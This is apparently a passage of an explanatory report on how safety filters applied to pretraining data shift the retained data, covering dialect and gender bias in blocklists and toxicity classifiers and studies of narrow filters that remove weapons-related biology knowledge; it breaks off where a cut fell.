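# How Safety Filtering of Pretraining Data Shifts What Remains, and Whether Reweighting Can Repair It

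## How a safety filter changes the data that remain

Pretraining is the first stage in building a large AI model. Developers collect text or images, mostly from the internet, and train the model to predict, for example, the next word of a document or the picture that belongs to a caption. Most of what the model knows about language and the world comes from this stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement on research needs, reports that researchers have found toxic, abusive and even illegal content in common pretraining datasets. Many developers therefore run a safety filter, a rule or classifier that removes items they judge harmful before training starts.

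A safety filter removes some of the original data and leaves the retained data. Ideally, the two datasets would differ only in the harmful content. In practice, other things change as well. For example, a dialect, a group of people, or a branch of biology may become rarer in the data. In this report, collateral shift means any change in the retained data, or in a model trained on them, beyond the loss of the content that the developers meant to remove.

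OpenAI's stated reason for filtering the data behind its image generator DALL·E 2 before training was that later training can always teach a model something new, but making it forget is much harder. If a developer instead trains the finished model to refuse bad requests, users can get around the refusals, according to Rathi and Radford (2026) in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They can use jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training) or fine-tuning (a short round of extra training), which anyone can do once a developer has published the model's weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current example of early filtering, which removed sexual content and personal data from the model's corpus, and mentions plans for further filters for individual harms.

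### How a filter decides

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes any document containing certain words. A classifier is more flexible. It is a model, usually a small one, that scores each document by how harmful it looks, and the developers remove everything above a chosen threshold.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a keyword blocklist and a classifier to try to keep weapons-relevant biology out of a language model. They had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology, then searched their whole training set for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of the terms to be flagged, and the stricter version of the filter removed the other 8.42%. For the last phase of training, they also tried a less strict version, in which a classifier reviewed the documents the blocklist had flagged.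 The blocklist alone removed 9.36% of the documents in that phase, while the blocklist and classifier together removed 4.96%, which means the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents.

A filter's recall is the share of harmful items that it removes, and its precision is the share of removed items that are harmful. The other removed items are false positives, harmless items removed by mistake. Lowering the threshold generally raises recall but lowers precision. OpenAI prioritized recall because it cared more about removing all the bad images than about keeping all the good ones. Its filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not violate its content policy.

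A safety classifier's precision can fall sharply when severe harm is rare. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of 975 documents that a classifier had rated severe. The audit confirmed 2.7% of them as severe and found 61% to be benign. Typical mistakes were domain-registration records, safety data sheets and source code. These false alarms did little harm because the classifier was used to mark documents for added commentary, so no data were lost. Deleting documents based on the same scores would have removed a lot of ordinary technical text.

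A high test score is also weak evidence that a classifier will work on real data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), an Anthropic study by Chen, Tucker and colleagues, compared several classifiers for weapons-related text. The best had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96 out of 1 on test documents written by a language model. But when the researchers added it as a second stage in a real filter, the resulting model answered dangerous questions slightly better than a model trained with no filter. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

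What counts as harmful also depends on who decides. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators which of 500 sentences they would remove from the web, and the annotators would have kept 88.5% of those that four pretraining filters had flagged. The researchers chose the sentences to include many on which automated systems disagreed, so this figure is not an error rate for the web at large. The annotators would have removed some advertisements for sex work as objectifying, but kept others because sex workers would otherwise go unrepresented. Whether such an advertisement is a false positive depends on which of these reasons one accepts.

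### The arithmetic of an uneven filter

Suppose that items with features x make up a share p(x) of the original data, and that each survives the filter with probability k(x), its keep probability. Then their share of the retained data is

q(x) = p(x) k(x) / K

where K is the overall share of items that the filter keeps, the average of k(x) over the original data. Dividing by K just makes the new shares add up to one. The same formula holds for a whole group if k stands for the average keep probability within it. A group's share stays the same only if its keep probability equals K, and the whole mix of groups stays the same only if k does not vary between them.

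In this invented example, the filter's false positive rate varies by dialect. The dataset has 10,000 documents, 1,000 in dialect A and 9,000 in dialect B. In each dialect, 2% of documents are harmful, and the filter removes all of them. It also wrongly removes 30% of the harmless documents in A and 3% of those in B.

| | Dialect A | Dialect B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
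| Harmful, removed | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Harmless, removed by mistake | 294 | 265 | 559 |
| Retained documents | 686 | 8,555 | 9,241 |
| Share of retained data | 7.4% | 92.6% | 100% |

The keep probability is 0.686 for A, about 0.951 for B, and about 0.924 overall (K). A's share of the data falls from 10% to 0.10 × 0.686 / 0.924, or 7.4%. The dialect loses about a quarter of its share even though its speakers' writing was no worse than anyone else's.

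This filter has perfect recall and removes less than 8% of the data, so someone who checked only one of those figures would probably not worry. Its precision of 26% shows that most of the removed documents were harmless, but not which dialect they came from. If the filter instead removed 30% of the harmless documents in each dialect, it would destroy nearly a third of the dataset, but A's share would still be exactly 10%. The mix depends on the ratio between the two dialects' keep probabilities, which can be far from 1 even when the filter removes little.

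### Where the shift comes from

In the example, false positives caused all of the shift, but a filter with no false positives would also change the mix if harmful content were more common in one group. If 10% of the documents in A and 2% of those in B were harmful, a filter that made no mistakes would reduce A's share to 9.3%. OpenAI suspected both causes when its filters removed more images of women than of men. The dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers may have been biased. A better classifier would fix the classifier bias but not the shift caused by differences in the dataset.

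Text about one subject also teaches a model things that are useful for neighbouring subjects, so removing it causes some loss that a count of documents does not measure. In research on filtering knowledge, the forget domain is the knowledge that a filter is meant to remove, and the retain domain is the knowledge it is meant to leave alone. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tracked biology as the closest part of the retain domain.

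Glarou and Jaggi (2026) adopted this design in *DETER*. They removed the most strongly medical documents from a corpus of educational web pages, up to 20% of all the text, and trained models of several sizes on the rest. They then measured the loss on the correct answers to test questions, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. In their largest model, with about a billion parameters, filtering raised the loss by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology and only 0.03 on general subjects. It is hard to say how much of the biology increase is lost carry-over, because a 20% cut probably removes some biology documents along with the medical ones, and the 0.44 would then include the effect of these false positives.

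Developers usually want a fixed amount of training data, so they replace what the filter removed. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool so that the filtered dataset would be as big as the unfiltered one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a blocklist that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data (the target was text about AI, not harmful content as such) and replaced the flagged text with random draws from the retained corpus. Both methods restore the volume but keep the proportions that the filter produced. In the two-dialect example, dialect A would stay at 7.4%.

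O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filled the gap with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science in the data about the same. The choice of replacements can affect the mix of data as much as the filter does. If the 759 missing documents in the example were all replaced from a new source in dialect B, A's share would drop further, to 6.9%. Replacing them all from a new source in dialect A would raise it to 14.4%, well above where it started.

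### How often a subject appears, and how

A filter can change the contexts in which a subject appears as well as its share of the data. Suppose that half of the 980 harmless documents in dialect A are song lyrics and half are news reports, and that all 294 documents the filter removes by mistake are lyrics. Lyrics then make up 29% of the remaining harmless A documents, down from 50%. A model trained on the filtered data would get less text in dialect A, and most of that text would be news. Adding more retained A documents at random would restore the dialect's share of the data but not the balance between lyrics and news.

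In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran several filters over web pages and looked up the occupations of the people named in the flagged sentences. For Western men, the occupations flagged most often were much the same as the most common ones in the data. For Western women, the occupation flagged most often was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common. Few people would object to removing those sentences, but doing so changes the selection of women who remain in the data more than the selection of men.

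### From the data to the model

A developer can measure how filtering shifts the data with little more than counting. To find out whether that shift changes the model, the developer has to train one model on the original data and another on the retained data, then compare them. This is expensive, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that poor data curation may only become apparent at the end of a long training run.

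OpenAI did make the comparison, using two copies of an earlier image model called GLIDE, one trained on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model already generated more images of men than of women, and the filtered model generated images of men almost exclusively.

The model can also change less than the data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image models still produced unsafe pictures when the training pool contained no image that the labelling system had rated unsafe. The rate of unsafe outputs was 23.1% when the pool contained real photographs instead of synthetic images. Contrary to what one might expect, later fine-tuning on only safe images raised the unsafe rate in every condition. The keep probabilities therefore can't be used to work out how much a model will shift, and evidence about data needs to be weighed separately from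 evidence about models.

Researchers disagree about how much these changes matter and how to respond to them. Critics of toxicity filters argue that they remove more data about some groups of people than others. Developers of narrow filters for weapons knowledge report that a well-aimed filter does little damage to anything else. Some statisticians hold that reweighting, which makes some training items count more than others, can restore the balance wherever some of the affected material remains. Sceptics of filtering scientific data argue that useful and dangerous knowledge are so entangled that removing the dangerous knowledge also removes much of the useful knowledge.

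## The case that filters remove some people's writing more than others'

Critics of toxicity filters argue that the filters often mistake a dialect or a subject for harm. The word "lesbian", for example, appears on pornography sites and in debates about marriage law, and some slurs are friendly when the people they once insulted use them among themselves. A word list can't tell these uses apart. A classifier might, but it learns from examples that people have labelled, and those labels can be wrong. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports that crowdworkers who don't know African American English often misjudge it as toxic. Abusive comments also tend to target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are common among the toxic examples, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse.

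If the critics are right, filters are less likely to keep harmless writing by or about these groups than other harmless writing, and the groups' share of the retained data falls.

### The C4 audit

The best-known measurement comes from C4, the English web pages on which Google trained its T5 language model. C4's makers removed every page containing a word from a public blocklist, which was originally written to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped this step and found that the blocklist had removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 7.6%. Those pages held 21% of the text, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

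They then estimated the dialect of each page. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest. Pages in African American English therefore had a keep probability of 0.58, against 0.924 for all pages, so the dialect's share of the data fell by about 37%.

Most of the removed pages were not pornography. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 of them into 50 clusters by vocabulary, and the 16 largely sexual clusters held 31% of the pages. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics. Pages outside the sexual clusters could still be offensive, so the remaining 69% were not necessarily removed in error.

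The researchers also searched for 22 kinds of identity terms, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Terms for sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with removal. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the list's makers wanted to remove, but the list also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people.

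The dialect figures come from a rather crude model. Dodge and colleagues used an existing statistical model that had learned which words go with which racial or ethnic group from 60 million tweets, the senders' locations, and US census data. The model gives each page a probability for each dialect, and they assigned the page to the most likely one. Nobody knows how well a model trained on tweets works on web pages in general.

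*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) checked some of its labels. Three native speakers of African American English, all with a background in linguistics or computational linguistics, read C4 pages that the model had assigned to the dialect. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the pages where the model's probability was between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those where it was above 0.9. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms or of rap artists' names. So probably less than half of the pages that the 42% figure describes are really in African American English.

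The model and the word list may also respond to the same words. The list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. The slur probably makes a page more likely to get the dialect label, and C4 excludes every page that contains it.

Even so, the finding probably holds for genuine African American English. Deas and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same model and the same list, and the number of pages labelled as African American English fell by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. Their readers found the dialect more often in the labelled pages that the list removed than in those it kept. If their sample is typical, the list removed genuine African American English at a higher rate than it removed mislabelled pages.

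But the list explains only a small part of the dialect's rarity. By the same count, African American English made up about one page in 880 before the list was applied and one in 1,300 afterwards. The rest of the rarity comes from the choice of web pages and from C4's other filters, including a strict test of whether a page is in English.

The list also changed which African American English remained. Before filtering, Deas and colleagues detected the missing "is" or "are" in sentences such as "he running" more often than any other grammatical feature, but it was far less common in the retained pages. They suggest that filtering may affect speakers differently depending on region and class. Of the retained pages in which the readers found features of the dialect, they thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these were posts by corporate social media accounts imitating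 the dialect to sell things.

The readers also judged 28.9% of the retained texts inappropriate for a language model to produce, and 24.5% stereotyping. Their agreement on both questions was little better than chance, so these rates are not very reliable. Both rates were higher before filtering, which suggests that the list partly worked as intended.

### People named on the web

The C4 audit tested a single word list. To find out what other developers do, Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the filtering methods into eight types, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, lists of blocked websites, and quality filters that keep text resembling a trusted source. For ten of the models in their overview, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, developers reported no filtering method. Other developers described theirs in only a sentence or two. Few had checked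 whether their filters affected minorities more than other people. The Dolma team was an exception and tested its toxicity classifier on several English dialects.

Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with about 103,000 pages in each sample. They used software to find people's names and match them to Wikipedia titles, then looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. An average sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people, 79% of them men. The table gives the percentage of sentences naming each group that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" means people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western ones, such as African Americans.

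| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (used for C4) | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API, toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText, toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
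| Quality filter, Wikipedia as model | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter, OpenWebText as model | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

When Western and post-colonial people are counted together, all the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that this is always the case, but it does not hold for every group. Hatebase removed a larger share of sentences about post-colonial men (0.6%) than about Western women (0.5%), and Perspective removed sentences about post-colonial women at the same rate as sentences about men. The only evidence of a gender difference with Perspective is a gap of 0.02 percentage points. The gap is much clearer for the Shutterstock list, FastText and profanity-check.

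The words that matched the lists support the critics' explanation. One of the five most frequent matches for Hatebase, a list of hateful terms, was "married to", which could appear in anyone's biography. The most frequent matches for the Shutterstock list included "dick", which is also a man's first name, so some sentences about men may have been removed by mistake.

A filter can remove text about one group several times as often as text about another and still barely change the mix, if it removes little of either. The Shutterstock list removed sentences about Western women almost twice as often as sentences about Western men, but it kept about 96% of the sentences about women and 98% of those about men. Western women's share of all mentions fell only from 17.3% to 17.0%. The C4 audit found a far larger shift because the filter kept only 58% of the text in African American English.

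The same filters probably have higher removal rates in real use. Stranisci and Hardmeier removed single sentences, whereas C4's makers deleted a whole page if it contained one word on their blocklist. Stranisci and Hardmeier's method also covers only people with a Wikipedia entry, and it counts whom a sentence mentions, not who wrote it. A filter could therefore remove a lot of writing by a minority while hardly affecting mentions of its famous members.

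In a follow-up, Stranisci and colleagues took sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged and searched them for words describing groups as well as for named people. The Shutterstock list had flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). Hatebase showed the opposite pattern, flagging 3.5% and 5.7% respectively, which the researchers attribute to the lack of transgender-related vocabulary in its list. These figures are not removal rates, because they leave out the sentences that no filter flagged, but they show that the choice of filter can determine which group loses more.

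### From filtered text to the model

A shift in the data does more harm if the model ends up worse at reading or writing the affected language. Xu and colleagues found such an effect when they tried to make GPT-2 less toxic after OpenAI had trained it, rather than by filtering its pretraining data. They tested four methods. One fine-tuned the model on non-toxic comments. The other three acted while the model was generating text: one used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state, one combined its predictions with those of a second model, and one generated ten continuations and chose the least toxic.

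The researchers measured the results with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The method that adjusted the internal state raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. When the researchers increased the strength of the method that used a second model, that ratio reached almost 400. Crowdworkers also compared the models' continuations of 100 tweets, half in each dialect. They rated the detoxified models lower on African American English for fluency, style and, above all, staying on topic.

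Xu and colleagues' results are good evidence that biased toxicity labels can damage a model's ability to use a dialect. They are weaker evidence about pretraining filters, because most of the damage they measured came from steering a finished model. Their fine-tuning method is the closest to pretraining filtering, since it also trains the model on text with the toxic examples removed.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, did filter the training data. They scored the pages of C4 with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, and removed every page above a threshold. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the pages. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on each version and compared it with a standard model trained on all of C4. (They also tested two methods that act during writing, but the following results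 come from the filtered training data.)

The standard model predicted text about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for text about actresses, and more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. The loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, although the standard model had predicted that text better than text about any other ethnic group. On tweets, filtering raised the loss more for African American English than for White-aligned English, and the standard model's loss was already higher for African American English (5.53, against 4.77).

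This experiment is the most direct evidence for the critics' view because it follows the effect from a filter through training to the finished model. Still, some of the extra loss may come from having less data. The strictest filter removed 78% of the pages, and the resulting model's overall loss was about the same as that of a standard model a third of its size. Training on less data might raise loss most on the rarest kinds of text, even if the filter were unbiased. Welbl and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but training a model on a random 22% of C4 would be a better test.

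The experiment also started from C4, whose word list had already removed much of the African American English. The standard model was therefore trained on filtered data too, and the experiment measured only the effect of adding a second filter.

Human ratings suggest that Perspective's mistakes were part of the problem. After strong detoxification, raters disagreed with Perspective about most of the texts it scored as likely toxic. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

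However, filtering also made the model's continuations less toxic for both dialects. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters gave the standard model's continuations of African American English tweets an average toxicity of 0.11, and the strictest filter cut this to 0.02. For White-aligned English, the score fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Raters scored only 100 texts per model and dialect, too few to say which dialect benefited more.

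Loss has a weakness as a measure of this kind of harm, which Welbl and colleagues show with a proof about filters on a model's output. If such a filter accepts at least a fraction ε of the model's texts, it can raise the loss per token on a document of n tokens by at most

−ln(ε) / n

For a document of 100 tokens and a filter that accepts at least 1% of texts, filtering can increase the loss by at most about 0.046. This small limit applies even if the filter blocks every text about an actress. The researchers warn that training-data filters have a similar problem. A large gap in loss between groups is a sign of bias, but a small gap doesn't show that the model treats the groups alike.

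### Quality filters and newer classifiers

A defender of safety filters can reply that quality filters change the data much more. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's table, the toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of the sentences about each group, while the quality filters removed between 11% and 45% and affected men more than women. The OpenWebText filter, which favours text like the pages that Reddit users link to and upvote, raised Western women's share of mentions from 17.3% to 20.0%, while the Shutterstock list lowered it by about a ninth as much. The OpenWebText filter also does little for safety, since it kept 69.3% of the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged but only 55% of all sentences.

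Quality filters also seem to disfavour African American English. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, and 13 gave pages in African American English lower average scores than pages in the comparison dialect. Those 13 included the only toxicity classifier tested and a filter that detects English.

Some of the low scores may be for lists of keywords rather than for dialect. The researchers selected pages that the dialect model gave a probability of at least 0.8, but their own readers had confirmed less than a third of the C4 pages in that range as dialect. In a second test they used interview transcripts, tweets and hip hop lyrics from known sources. Most of the filters favoured the transcripts, which are closest to everyday speech. Few such transcripts are online, so Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources affects the dialect's representation more than the choice of filter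 does.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of whose pages filters remove. It extracted website owners' occupations, interests and locations from the "about" pages of 10.3 million sites, then applied ten quality or language filters to another page from each site. It did not test safety filters or measure race and gender. One quality filter was trained to give higher scores to text like Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. When set to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, it removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. A language detector removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, partly because many of the Eastern Asian pages mixed English with another language.

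Lucy and colleagues found that the filters removed organisations' pages more often than individuals', although they had expected the filters to favour organisations, which can pay for editing. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and the scores of its pages.

The comparison with quality filters is a good reason not to blame safety filters for most of the imbalance in training data. But safety filters still add to it, because developers usually run both. If each filter keeps 80% of the pages written in a dialect, and their decisions are independent, only 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of those pages would remain.

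Defenders also say that the worst results come from word lists, which developers have partly replaced with classifiers. Anthropic, for example, used classifiers to filter out weapons-related text. Among the models in Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey, Qwen and OLMo used toxicity classifiers, and Gemma used both classifiers and rules. A classifier can use context, so it should make fewer mistakes like the "married to" one.

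How much a classifier removes depends heavily on its threshold. Stranisci and Hardmeier used Perspective with a threshold of 0.8, which removed about 0.1% of sentences. Welbl and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2 and below, which removed between 15% and 78% of pages. Even their mildest filter removed about twice as much of the data as C4's word list had. The harm they found to minority text is therefore evidence about aggressive filtering, and it may be much smaller, or too small to detect, when a classifier removes 1% of the data or less.

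Newer classifiers also show dialect bias. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters that check users' prompts to image generators, using the same prompts translated into several dialects without changing their meaning. One classifier wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, a variety spoken by many Mexican Americans. The rate for Indian English was almost the same as for standard English, and the rate for Jamaican English was about half that. Another filter in the study missed more of the toxic prompts when they were in dialect.

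These filters don't select training data, but the test isolates the effect of dialect better than the C4 audit could, because each prompt has a counterpart with the same meaning. The results vary so much between dialects and classifiers that a developer can't assume a new filter is biased in the same way as an old one, or that it is unbiased.

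## The case that a narrow filter leaves other abilities intact

People use insults and sexual language when writing about almost anything, so a toxicity filter can remove text on almost any subject. Researchers who filter out dangerous scientific information argue that it is easier to isolate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model learns precise scientific facts from only a small subset of its training documents. If so, a developer could remove those documents and the model would still learn nearly everything else.

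Three teams have trained models with and without a narrow filter and compared their abilities. One team filtered out text related to biological weapons, another filtered out text about weapons of mass destruction in general, and the third filtered out viral proteins. All three found that the filtered models lost some of the targeted knowledge and little else.

### Filtering out bioweapons knowledge

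O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion tokens came from about 410 million web documents. Half of the last 50 billion came from web pages and half from other material, mainly scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, and sets of questions and instructions. All the models had the same design and training settings. The researchers trained the filtered models on some documents twice, so that every model was trained on the same amount of text. Any difference between the models should therefore come from the filters or from random variation between training runs.

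The strong filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from the team's blocklist of risky biology terms. The weak filter differed only in the last phase, when it kept the flagged documents that the classifier had cleared.

To measure the targeted knowledge, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions that experts wrote about biology related to weapons. A model that answers them correctly probably also contains more of the dangerous knowledge, although the answers are not dangerous in themselves. Some questions are easy to game, since always picking the longest option scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a second version, with 1,076 questions, in which they left the options out of the prompt and compared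 the probability the model assigned to each answer.

Four tests measured general ability. MMLU has exam questions on 57 subjects, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag, it picks the most plausible continuation of a story.

The scores below come from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page where the non-profit lab EleutherAI released the models. They also cover a third, "extra weak" filter, which removed a document only if the classifier rated it more than 50% likely to be risky, compared with about 1% for the weak filter.

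| | No filter | Extra weak filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, first phase | 0% | 0.94% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed, last phase | 0% | 2.02% | 4.96% | 9.36% |
| WMDP-Bio, options shown | 43.0% | 38.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, options hidden | 36.3% | 29.4% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 44.1% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| PIQA | 76.4% | 77.0% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
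| LAMBADA | 47.1% | 46.9% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| HellaSwag | 55.8% | 55.3% | 55.8% | 55.9% |
| Average of the four general tests | 56.1% | 55.8% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

The strong filter brought accuracy down to the level of guessing when the options were hidden, but the models with the weak and strong filters still scored about ten points above chance when the options were shown. To check whether the filtered models were simply less used to multiple-choice questions, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model extra training on almost 99,000 documents of such questions, after removing those that the blocklist flagged. Both models improved by about two points, and the gap of about ten points between them remained, which suggests that the weak-filter model knew less.

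The general scores changed much less. The average fell by about half a point with the strong filter and rose by 1.8 points with the weak one. Nearly all of that rise came from LAMBADA, where scores were unstable, so it doesn't show that filtering improves a model. The unfiltered model scored 63.0% on LAMBADA before the last phase of training and 47.1% after it.

The clearest sign of general damage is the strong filter's 1.7-point drop on MMLU, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as slight, but this drop may be due to chance. Before the last training phase, the unfiltered model scored 42.8% on MMLU, the model with the strong filter 43.5%, and a model whose first phase used both the blocklist and the classifier 41.0%. The third model had lost fewer documents than the second but scored lower, so differences of a point or two probably arise by chance between training runs. The same randomness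 could also hide a real loss of that size.

Filtering also preserved the HellaSwag score better than circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Circuit breaking lowered the unfiltered model's score by 5.3 points, although a variant with additional training lowered it by only 0.8. None of the filters in the table lowered the score by more than half a point.

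### An imprecise filter with small effects

These results are more surprising because the blocklist was imprecise. When the researchers tested it on labelled documents, including some from the web, it found 98% of the risky ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were risky. They did not measure its precision on the full training data. However, the extra weak filter removed only about a ninth as many first-phase documents as the blocklist alone, so the project's own classifier scored most of the flagged documents as more likely harmless than risky.

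The researchers also read a few of the documents that the weak filter removed from the last phase. Some were biomedical papers, such as a study of patients with hepatitis B. Others had nothing to do with biology, including a report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an article about a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying.

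The filters therefore caused a considerable collateral shift in the data but changed general test scores little. O'Brien and colleagues write that this surprised them. They now think removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much, and they expect better filters to achieve more while removing far less.

The extra weak filter gives that expectation some support. Averaged over the two versions of WMDP-Bio, it lowered the score by 6.0 points, compared with 9.8 for the strong filter. It had about 60% of the strong filter's effect but removed only about 11% as many documents in the first phase. A developer who wanted the other 40% would have to remove much more harmless text, at least with this classifier.

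### The nearest harmless subject

If filtering causes damage, it should appear first in biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore looked separately at MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, which cover knowledge that a developer would want to keep. They show these results in a bar chart without giving the figures, and describe the filters' effects on the general tests in that chart as minor. Their statement that they saw no apparent net loss is about abilities outside biology.

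The biology result is good evidence against a collapse but weak evidence against a small loss, because the two subjects have about 450 questions between them. With that many questions, a score of around 50% has a margin of error of four or five points in each direction.

The researchers left virology and medical genetics out of this biology test because both overlap heavily with WMDP-Bio. They also left both subjects out of the non-biology score. This makes sense if virology belongs to the forget domain, but a doctor or vaccine researcher might well put most of it in the retain domain and count a loss there as collateral damage.

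Another experiment suggests that the filtered models could still read and reason about biology. The researchers used another language model to help write 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. This is a weakness in a safeguard, since a user may be able to supply the missing facts. But it also means that the filter removed facts without much harm to the skills needed to use them.

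### Anthropic's weapons filter

Chen and colleagues tried to remove a broader range of material, covering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They fine-tuned a small language model on labelled examples and used it as the filter. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They describe the model behind their main result only as medium-sized and do not state what share of the data the filter removed. They read samples of the flagged documents and found that these matched the information they wanted to remove.

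On weapons-related questions from WMDP, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. That is only 2.9 percentage points, but the researchers call it a 33% reduction because a model that knows nothing would still score 25% by guessing. They compare how far each model is above that level:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's lead over random guessing was about 33% smaller than the unfiltered model's. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter reduced their model's lead by 42% on the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio, and their weak filter reduced it by 50%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different questions.

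This way of counting is fair, but it magnifies small errors when the lead is small. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy an uncertainty of 0.4 points. If these are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 22% and 44%. The calculation could also understate the loss of knowledge. If part of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead came from picking out likely answers among the options, filtering would not have removed that part.

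The researchers tested five harmless abilities. They measured how well the model predicted prose and code, and how accurately it answered mathematics questions, MMLU as a whole, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. At the threshold they chose, none of the five tests showed a statistically significant drop in performance.

Mathematics was the least clear of the five. The score fell at some thresholds and rose at others. A weapons filter has no obvious way to improve a model's mathematics, so most of this variation is probably noise, which makes the test a poor detector of small losses.

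When the researchers set the filter more aggressively, the model mainly lost ability in chemistry and biology. This is what we would expect if damage spreads from the filtered topic to the subjects closest to it. The result also fits the case for narrow filters, since the loss stayed mostly within related subjects and a milder threshold avoided any detectable loss. Any claim that a filter leaves other abilities intact therefore applies only to a particular threshold.

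Chen and colleagues compared several thresholds on these tests before presenting one in detail. If the results influenced their choice, chance may have made the chosen threshold look slightly better than it is. A drop that is not statistically significant may also be real, because a noisy test can easily miss a small loss.

### Protein models that never saw a virus

The third study was better able to rule out small losses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reports the results of training protein models without viral data. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities and research groups. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The models treat this string as text and learn by predicting letters that the researchers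 have hidden.

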